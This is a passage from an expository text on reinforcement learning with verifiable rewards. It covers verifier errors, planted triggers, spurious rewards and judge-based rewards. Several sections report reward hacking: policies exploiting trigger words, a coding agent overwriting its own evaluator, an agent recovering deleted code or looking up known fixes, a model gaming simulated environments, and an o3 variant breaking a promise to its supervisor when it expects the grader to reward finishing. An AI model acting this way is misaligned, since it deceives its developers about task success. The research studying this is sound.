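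The policy also has to present its answer in a form the verifier can read. Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Curriculum*, found that a recipe that worked well for a Qwen model gave negligible gains on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama base model did not follow instructions reliably, so its answers were hard to extract. Training worked after they switched to a version that could already follow instructions and they ordered the math problems from medium to hard. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each helped.

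A rare success is useful only if the policy reached it by a sound method. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that two Qwen models did better when trained on easy and medium mathematics problems than when hard problems were also included. Training on a single hard problem sometimes improved the model and sometimes made it worse. On one geometry problem, the policy earned the reward by giving the correct answer, 40, without any reasoning. GRPO can strongly reinforce such lucky guesses, because a single correct response in a group of 64 has an advantage of +7.9.

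Even with a perfect verifier, a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as the policy improves. The policy eventually always solves problems it once solved half the time, and those problems then provide no signal. A long run therefore needs a continuing supply of harder problems.

### Does the check cover what the developer wants?

R1-Zero met the other two conditions, but its reward covered only correct answers and format, not clear explanations or consistent use of one language. It solved 77.9% of the AIME problems but followed fewer than half of the instructions in IF-Eval.

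A developer can sometimes add another check. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics performance about the same and slightly reduced coding performance. DeepSeek used it anyway because people find responses in a consistent language easier to read.

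Checking outputs with a program helps much less when the task is to write a letter of advice. If the program checks only length and language, the model will learn only to write letters of the right length in the right language. To teach it anything else about writing a good letter, GRPO needs some judgement of quality.

### How practice has changed

Developers have made changes to GRPO that affect how well it works with each kind of reward. One of the main changes is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Bay and Yearick show the effect of this change when rewards are 0 or 1. The update for a prompt is then a size multiplied by a direction, the difference between the average gradients of the correct and wrong responses. The table shows the size for groups of eight.

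| Correct responses | Advantage of each with division | Update size with division | Update size without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Division raises the influence of a group with one success from 44% to 66% of that of an evenly split group. This helps the policy learn from hard problems if its rare successes are sound, but it also gives more weight to lucky guesses.

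Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, using one adjustable number per problem instead of a language model. After 150 steps, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. DAPO improved fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation did not include lucky guesses or faulty reasoning, so it shows only the benefit of emphasising hard problems.

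DeepSeek left out the division by the standard deviation for V3.2. Omitting it also suits learned rewards, because tiny differences between scores then have only a tiny effect. In the earlier example, the advantages of the eight letters would be +0.015 and −0.005. DeepSeek also adjusted the KL penalty for each kind of task, and found that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

Combining several rewards creates another problem, because GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with different combinations of rewards (*G3PO*, 2026). Suppose a response can earn one point for being correct and one for being clear, and GRPO uses the total. If one response in a group of two earns both points and the other earns none, their advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages are the same if both responses are wrong and only one is clear. A method called GDPO normalises each reward separately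 before adding them, which gives +2 and −2 in the first group and +1 and −1 in the second. This matters when a developer combines a verifier with other rewards to cover more of what people want.

DeepSeek's recent models use GRPO both with and without learned judgements. For V3.2, DeepSeek used rules to reward reasoning and agent tasks, and a judge with a written rubric for each general prompt. For V4, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it first trained separate specialists with GRPO, using simple verifiers or test cases where it could. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself grades responses using rubrics, replacing the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's grading along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations, but the reward still comes from a learned model, which can make mistakes.

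DeepSeek then combined more than ten specialists into one model without using rewards. In this step, called on-policy distillation, the new model writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. Distillation replaced the stage in which V3.2 learned from verifiers and judges together. But the specialists were trained with those same kinds of reward, so the final model can still inherit behaviour that a faulty reward produced in them.

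## How far can a verifier be trusted?

DeepSeek used rules to train R1-Zero because policies had exploited its learned reward models. But verifiers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of these mistakes, found that verifiers often reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones, and that the harm depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause the mistake. In contrast, one technical survey presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, arguing that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

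### What random errors do

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Let f be the share of wrong responses that it accepts and n the share of correct responses that it rejects. If the policy succeeds with probability p, it earns rewards for a share p × (1 − n) of its responses that are correct and a share (1 − p) × f that are wrong. Adding the two gives

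average reward = f + p × (1 − n − f)

With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7p. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time receives 0.31 on average, and one that succeeds 60% of the time receives 0.52. The better policy still receives more, but the gap is 0.21 instead of the 0.30 that a perfect verifier would give.

Subtracting the group average removes the first f, so it doesn't affect training. The factor 1 − n − f, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J, does affect it. When n + f is below 1, J is positive and the policy gets more reward by being right more often. When J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, the policy gets more reward by being wrong.

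In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation slightly changes the size of the effect. When a policy solves a problem a quarter of the time and the verifier is perfect, the advantages of correct and wrong responses differ by 2.31. If f and n are both 0.2, the verifier accepts 35% of the responses and the average difference is 0.6 / √(0.35 × 0.65), or 1.26, so the push towards correct answers is a little over half as strong as with a perfect verifier.

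In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive from this that random errors slow training but do not change its final result, as long as J is positive. They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping some test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| False positives, f | False negatives, n | J | Solved after training |
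|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost almost everything it had learned when J was slightly negative. At J = 0.3, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives. All the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they do not show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

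With a KL penalty, an imperfect verifier lowers the success rate the policy can reach, however long training lasts. A correct response receives on average only J more reward than a wrong one, so the policy that maximises the objective multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response by e^(J/β) instead of e^(1/β). If the reference model succeeds 25% of the time and β = 0.5, the best policy succeeds 71% of the time with a perfect verifier but only 48% of the time with J = 0.5.

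Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4, a value at which the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

### How often verifiers are wrong

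Programs that compare final answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. For example, a program that compares strings treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but on average the checkers reject 7 to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65%. Results also depend heavily on the checkers' settings. In one audit, four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference.

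Using a language model to compare answers can reduce these rejections of correct answers, but it tends to accept more wrong ones. In one comparison on MATH-500, though, the language model did worse on both counts. It rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (J = 0.50), while a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones (J = 0.90). Judging open-ended answers, which have no reference answer, is even harder.

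Test suites for code also tend to accept incorrect programs. Lambert's example for the Fibonacci function tests only the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for every other input passes all three. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for the short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, models' measured success fell by up to 29%.

Larger software projects have the same weakness. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems reported on GitHub, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Ordinary wrong patches would pass less often because the attacker searched for patches that pass, but reinforcement learning does this too. Having a language model write extra tests may only exchange this error for the opposite one. In the same study, 62% of such tests were defective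 and rejected the correct patch.

Proof checkers are the most reliable verifiers, but they check a proof only against the formal statement they are given. If someone translates a problem into the proof language Lean and accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them. A policy can then earn the reward with a valid proof that has nothing to do with the original problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 defects, including statements that were vacuously true and others that could not be proved.

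### Errors that a policy can learn to repeat

The formula treats f as a constant, but f is an average over the wrong responses the policy currently writes. Suppose a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word, and 1% of wrong responses contain it. Then f is 0.01 and the verifier looks excellent. If the policy learns to include the word every time, f becomes 1 and J can no longer be positive. The verifier's error rate rises even though its rule stays the same, as happens with a fixed reward model.

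In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained policies to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the share of correct answers after up to 500 steps.

| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
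| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors do little harm in most cases. The policies also worked around the false negative by avoiding the rejected format while still giving the right answer. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected everything written in English, and Qwen learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese.

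The last three errors are false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models started their responses with the word and otherwise reasoned much as before. Soon nearly every response earned a reward of 1, which left GRPO with no learning signal. When the trigger was "python", the models learned to replace the arithmetic with Python-like code and made-up output.

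To find out what separates the two cases, the team trained OLMo with 51 other phrases as triggers, one at a time. Phrases that were common from the start and usually appeared in worse answers led to collapse. Phrases that usually appeared in better answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases from worse answers mostly disappeared before the policy could exploit them. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error did not harm it.

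A verifier's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well training will go. Egashira and colleagues also took a verifier that accepted answers within a margin on either side of the right one, and narrowed it to accept only those on one side. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse policies, probably because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. How consistently a verifier makes an error also matters. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

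Using a perfect verifier some of the time can limit the damage. Using it on one step in ten was enough to prevent the plateaus, although learning was still delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the policy generally kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

These were simple sums and artificial errors, but Gupta and Joshi found similar failures with real verifiers. One language model used as a verifier tended to accept phrases that only introduce an argument, and 94% of the outputs from a policy trained against it were "Thought Process:". In a milder case, incomplete tests for a set of basic Python problems inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on other problems, and the policy did not learn to target the gaps over 800 steps.

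### Gaming the tests in code

Coding agents can search files, run commands and sometimes change the tests, so they have more ways to cheat than writing a wrong program that happens to pass. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The policy's early cheating failed and became less frequent, but it later found a way that worked. By the end it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

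Agents can also pass good tests in ways that teach them little. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks that start from a working project with many tests. An agent deletes the code for one feature while keeping the rest working, and Composer 2.5 has to write that feature again, with the tests providing the reward. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its file format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies its inputs. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface it needed.

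The tests correctly accept a rebuilt feature that works, so these are not false positives in the sense of the formula. But Cursor wanted to reward writing the feature, and the tests reward recovering it just as much. Recovery doesn't help a user who asks for a new feature, because the agent has no deleted copy to find. Automated monitoring of the agent's actions alerted Cursor to the workarounds, which the test results alone would not have revealed. Composer had already found loopholes in the rewards from its live users, such as making invalid tool calls on hard tasks.

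Cursor later measured how common such shortcuts are on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real software problems. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the known fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted the internet, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of each drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. But the drop for Opus is much smaller than the share of fixes it looked up, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks itself. In training, a reward based on the tests would reinforce looking up the answer even on tasks the model could solve on its own.

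Closing such loopholes often has little downside once someone has found them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, securing the graders for tool-use tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

### When random rewards seem to work

If a coin flip decides every reward, f and n are both 0.5 and J is zero, so the policy should learn nothing. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on newer problems from AIME 2025.

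The team's explanation is that GRPO's clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well for it, so strengthening the habit raises its score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. It attributes them to the model's strength, since random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model is usually right.

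*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought stable improvement.

Memorised problems cannot fully explain the gains, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated problems too. The paper compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more carefully chosen data. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

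| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run ended at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the model being trained. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had much of the necessary ability and needed only a small change to use it. Much also depended on luck, since one run reached 80% but the average gain in that group was 4.5 points. This is roughly what we would expect if random rewards push each run in an arbitrary direction and more of those directions improve a capable model.

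The contents of the prompt also mattered. When the team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, one run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

The researchers have not settled on an explanation, but whatever it is, a higher score after training is weak evidence that the reward measured anything useful. If a new reward adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500, a random reward might have added as many. A convincing test would repeat the run with random rewards, use several random seeds and more than one family of models, and evaluate on problems written after the models were trained, all of which Gupta and Joshi recommend. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

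### Which shift remains?

A sound verifier avoids one of the main problems with reward models because it does not need new labels as the policy changes. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77 whichever policy answers and however unusual its reasoning. This advantage is smaller when the verifier is itself a language model. In one study, such a verifier, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

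Even with a perfect verifier, the tasks a model trains on can differ from what users ask for, because developers choose tasks that a program can check. In its report on Composer 2, Cursor compared two public benchmarks of checkable software problems with a benchmark built from its own engineers' requests. The typical public problem has a reference solution that changes 7 to 10 lines of code and a description of 1,185 to 3,055 characters. The engineers' requests typically needed 181 changed lines and came with only 390 characters of description. Someone writing a task for automatic testing has to spell out what counts as correct, whereas much of the work in a real request is deciding what the person wants. A policy trained only on automatically tested tasks gets little practice at deciding this.

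The training environment may also differ from the real one in ways that the policy can detect. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulation to get a better reward. He gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how often this happens.

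A policy may go further and learn to look for what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. For an early version, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the copy taught that it rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version also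 followed the grader's preference on coding style more than the early one did, clearly on two of the four main tests and less consistently on the other two. The released o3 had further training, so these figures do not describe it. But they suggest that a model can behave well throughout training because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Its behaviour in training would then give developers little assurance about what it will do when it believes that nobody is grading or that the grader rewards something else.

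## Can a task without a verifier be given a checkable reward?

Many questions have a right answer that a simple program cannot recognise. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that rules can check the answers to about 60% of the mathematics problems in its exam data, and 45% of the questions when other subjects are included. Researchers have looked for ways to reward answers to such questions, and even letters of advice, without training a model of human preferences. Most of these methods start from a reference answer.

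### Scoring reasoning by where it leads

A policy's own probabilities can show whether its reasoning leads to the right answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this idea in a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning z about a question x and stops before the answer. The training program then appends the reference answer y* and looks up how probable the policy finds it:

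reward = π(y* | x, z)

Suppose the policy reasons about the prime-number question four times. Twice it lists the primes correctly and then gives 77 a probability of 0.9. Once it leaves out 2 and once it counts 1 as a prime, and both times it gives 77 a probability of 0.1. VeriFree subtracts the average of the other three rewards from each reward. The sound attempts get an advantage of 0.9 − 0.37 = +0.53, and the flawed ones get −0.53.

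With an ordinary verifier, the policy would write an answer and receive a reward of 1 if the answer was 77. After the sound reasoning, it would write 77 90% of the time, so the average reward would also be 0.9. The two methods have the same objective if only one string counts as correct. VeriFree's gradient is usually less noisy because it does not depend on which answer the policy writes.

The update also raises the probability of the reference answer after the reasoning, in proportion to the reward. Two earlier methods gave this part of the update the same weight however poor the reasoning was. If the reference answer is 77, they would train the policy to give it even after reasoning that adds up to 75, and Zhou and colleagues suspect this encourages bad reasoning.

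Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They also trained the same models with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that decides whether an answer matches the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the judge. For the two smaller models, the methods' final scores differed by no more than about half a point. VeriFree also uses less memory because it needs no second model.

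The method still needs a reference answer for every question, and the answer has to be short. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. A correct answer can also take several forms, so if the reference is 8/5, reasoning that leads the policy to write 1.6 gets little reward. This seems to matter little, at least in mathematics, where adding equivalent answers to the training data improved results only slightly.

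### Longer reference answers

Because token probabilities multiply, one unlikely word can ruin the score of a whole answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the average instead:

reward = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

Here p_1 to p_n are the probabilities that the policy gives to the n tokens of the reference answer. In the paper's example, the tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.006 and 0.032, a fivefold difference that might come only from a choice of synonym, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

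Some reference answers are easy to guess without reasoning. RLPR therefore subtracts the score the reference answer gets when the policy skips the reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. It also leaves out prompts whose rewards are all similar, much as DAPO leaves out groups that are all correct or all wrong.

The table shows average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Yu and colleagues trained with RLPR on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics.

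| Starting model | Before | Rule-based verifier | Trained judge | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.9% | 25.3% | – | – | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6% | 38.5% | – | – | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.9% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 49.4% | 53.6% |

RLPR scored highest each time, but its lead over a rule-based verifier was clear only for Llama and was about one point for Qwen and Gemma. Using the average matters for longer answers. When Yu and colleagues went back to using the product instead of the average, accuracy on TheoremQA, which tests applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

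Even where a verifier exists, the probabilities might add information, such as that 199 is closer than 1 to a correct answer of 200. Yu and colleagues added them to a rule-based reward for mathematics. Accuracy rose by 4 points on TheoremQA but fell by 1 point on another test, so the benefit is uncertain.

Neither method uses a separate model that the policy could exploit, and the policy cannot copy the reference answer because it does not see that answer while reasoning. But averaging gives a decisive word no more weight than any other, and that weight shrinks as the reference answer gets longer. Suppose the reference answer is "ice is less dense than liquid water" and each word is one token. The word "less" decides whether the answer is right. Raising its probability from 0.05 to 0.95 adds 0.13 to the average. Raising the probabilities of "liquid" and "water" from 0.5 to 0.95 each adds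 the same amount, and a policy could achieve that by using the phrase "liquid water" in its reasoning.

Yu and colleagues have some evidence that the reward works well despite this weakness. They had people mark responses to 50 general questions as right or wrong, then measured how often each kind of reward scored a right response above a wrong one. A trained judge scored 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5, and the probability reward scored more than 0.8. The probability reward also had almost no correlation with length, so writing more would not have raised it. However, these responses came from a model that had not been trained on the reward, and a model that had been might have learned to exploit the weakness.

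Probability rewards can work for the question about ice, because an explanation of how water expands when it freezes makes "less dense" a likely conclusion. They do not work for the letter of advice, because **any reference letter is only one of many good letters**. If the reference advises the reader to move and the policy's reasoning makes an equally good case for staying, the reference becomes less probable and the reward falls. The product of the token probabilities would also be too small to be useful for a text this long. Even if every token had a probability of 50%, a 400-token letter would have a probability of about 10^−120.

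### Asking a model whether two answers match

A judge model can compare the policy's answer with the reference and allow for differences in wording. Su and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters. They first ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 exam questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging four responses to each. This produced 160,000 responses labelled as matching the reference or not, which they used to train the smaller judge. The policy was improving as it generated these responses, so the judge learned from the kind of answer it would later grade.

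The judge receives the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the response. It outputs yes or no, and is instructed to output no if the response is unclear. The reward is the verdict or the probability the judge assigns to "yes". Using the probability helped in some runs on college subjects, where it is often debatable whether an answer matches the reference, and made little difference in others.

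Su and colleagues compared this judge with a rule that accepts a response if it contains the reference answer. Their mathematics questions had long reference answers, averaging 34 to 54 words. The table shows accuracy after training on different numbers of questions.

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, judge | College subjects, rule | College subjects, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
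| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

More training kept helping when the judge gave the reward, but accuracy on college subjects fell steadily with the rule-based reward. This may be because a policy can satisfy the rule by naming several answers at once or by imitating the phrasing of an exam key. The small judge did about as well as the 72-billion-parameter model that had labelled its training data.

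That larger model also graded the final results, so a mistake it had passed on to the small judge would look like an improvement. This is probably not a large problem here, since the larger model's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa above 0.86). In the version published in 2026, Su and colleagues report that strong language models also agree closely with people when the models have a reference answer to compare against. Having a reference answer makes the judge's task much easier than that of an ordinary reward model, which has to decide what is good without one.

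Even when its task is easier, a fixed judge is as exposed to distribution shift as a fixed reward model, so a policy can learn to exploit it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested judges trained to match answers in mathematics. These judges classified a fixed set of answers much better than general-purpose models did, but during long training runs the reward suddenly surged as the policy learned to exploit them.

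Answer matching works well for the question about ice, because a judge can recognise that the pupil's explanation means the same as the reference. It fails when the reference is only one of several good answers, which is always the case with letters of advice and can happen even in exams. Su and colleagues made their college questions by removing the wrong options from multiple-choice questions. Without its options, a question that asks for an example of a mammal has thousands of correct answers, but the judge would accept only one.

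### Turning a letter into a multiple-choice question

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a reference letter. The policy sees a request and two responses in random order, reasons about which is better, and answers A or B. A program then checks the choice against a label. For the letter of advice, the policy would read two letters and earn a reward of 1 for picking the better one.

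Zhang and colleagues took their labels from existing preference datasets, and their 20,000 questions are ordinary preference pairs. The program can therefore check whether the policy agrees with an earlier judgement, but not whether that judgement was right.

This arrangement avoids one kind of distribution shift. The two letters stay the same throughout training, so their label stays equally accurate however much the policy changes. But the policy is trained to choose between letters, whereas users will ask it to write them. Training on choices alone made its written responses very short. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a second reward from a conventional reward model, with a weight of 0.1 and a small set of prompts. The method therefore still uses a model of human preference, though much less than usual.

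The table shows average scores on seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction-following. The tests use different scales, so the averages are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Starting model | Before | Reward model only | Multiple choice with some reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
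| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The first two models, which already wrote long reasoning before they answered, gained the most. For the third, which did not, the difference was only half a point. The methods in the table also used different prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave both the same prompts, the advantage for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shrank from 3.3 points to 1.8.

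They also trained that model with DPO on the same preference pairs, and it reached only 33.8. Learning to reason about a pair may therefore improve a policy more than raising the probability of the better response does. The DPO run did not use a reward model, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the multiple-choice format.

A policy can earn this reward without learning anything about good letters. It will guess right half the time, and training will then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess. If the better letter is usually longer, the policy can learn to pick by length. Shuffling the order of the responses stops it from always choosing A, but not from using shortcuts like length. Still, this is the only method using a label or reference that can be applied to the letter of advice.

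### Does training on mathematics carry over?

A developer could also leave the letter unscored, train the policy on tasks with verifiers, and hope that it gets better at writing letters too. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of how far skills transfer by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other was trained using GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

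| Test | Before | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| HaluEval, recognising made-up answers | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but imitation damaged other abilities and GRPO did not. The policy trained with GRPO also stayed closer to the original in KL divergence. This fits how the methods work, because GRPO reweights responses the policy already writes, while imitation trains it to match another model's text. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared more than 20 published models.

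The exact sizes of these effects are less certain. The imitation copy scored near 2%, probably because it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. The starting model had no post-training, so some of GRPO's gain on conversational questions may come from learning to answer questions at all. Instruction following, which had less room for that kind of gain, improved by less than a point.

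None of these tests asks for writing or advice. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested several models trained on mathematics with real user requests and creative writing tasks, and concluded that their reasoning transfers poorly. Here are the results for four models built from Qwen2.5 7B:

| Training | WildBench, real requests | AlpacaEval 2, general requests | Creative writing |
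|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat with a reward model | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen's own post-training | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |

The model trained on mathematics is well behind on real requests, but it is far better than the model it started from. In creative writing, it scores above Qwen's own chat model and nearly as high as the model trained with a reward model. Different teams trained these models, so this is not a controlled comparison. Much of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer and then stop, which a model fresh from pretraining does badly. R1-Zero, which was also trained only on checkable tasks, was weak at general writing.

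Despite the gap on real requests, reasoning can help with them. Bhaskar and colleagues used a reward model to train pairs of models on the same chat prompts, with only one model in each pair reasoning before it answered. The reasoning models scored 3 to 7 points higher on average across chat tests. To get this benefit, the policy seems to need practice on everyday requests and a score for the result.

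The type of checkable task may also matter. *VerIF* (2025) describes training on instructions with verifiable constraints. General performance did not decline, and scores rose on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. This training is closer to everyday use than algebra is, since a user might ask for a letter under 500 words that avoids legal terms.

### Factual answers and admitting ignorance

For factual questions, a policy should also abstain when its answer would probably be wrong. The usual 0/1 reward discourages this. Abstaining earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that RLVR can turn abstentions into confident answers, and that some reported gains in accuracy partly reflect more attempts. A developer who relies on transfer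 could therefore get a policy that solves more problems but is also more likely to invent facts, such as the rules of a user's pension.

Rewarding "I don't know" can cause the opposite problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found that a model may stop attempting school mathematics problems if abstaining earns more reward than an attempt does on average.

Huan and colleagues' results on HaluEval show that training on mathematics does not always make a model worse with facts. But *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that openly available reasoning models have become less faithful to their sources and worse at interpreting images. It attributes such losses to long training with nothing to preserve older skills, and recommends mixing general data into the training.

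Mixing mathematics and chat prompts in training can also help with chat. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a policy on equal numbers of each, and it improved at both. The verifier could score only the mathematics, so the chat responses still needed a reward model.

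## Can written rubrics and model judges replace a verifier?

When no program can score a response, a rubric is an alternative to a reward model. Someone lists what a good response to a particular prompt should contain, and a judge checks the response against the list. The judge is a language model prompted to grade. The hope is that it can answer several narrow questions more reliably than one broad question about quality.

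### Scoring a letter with a rubric

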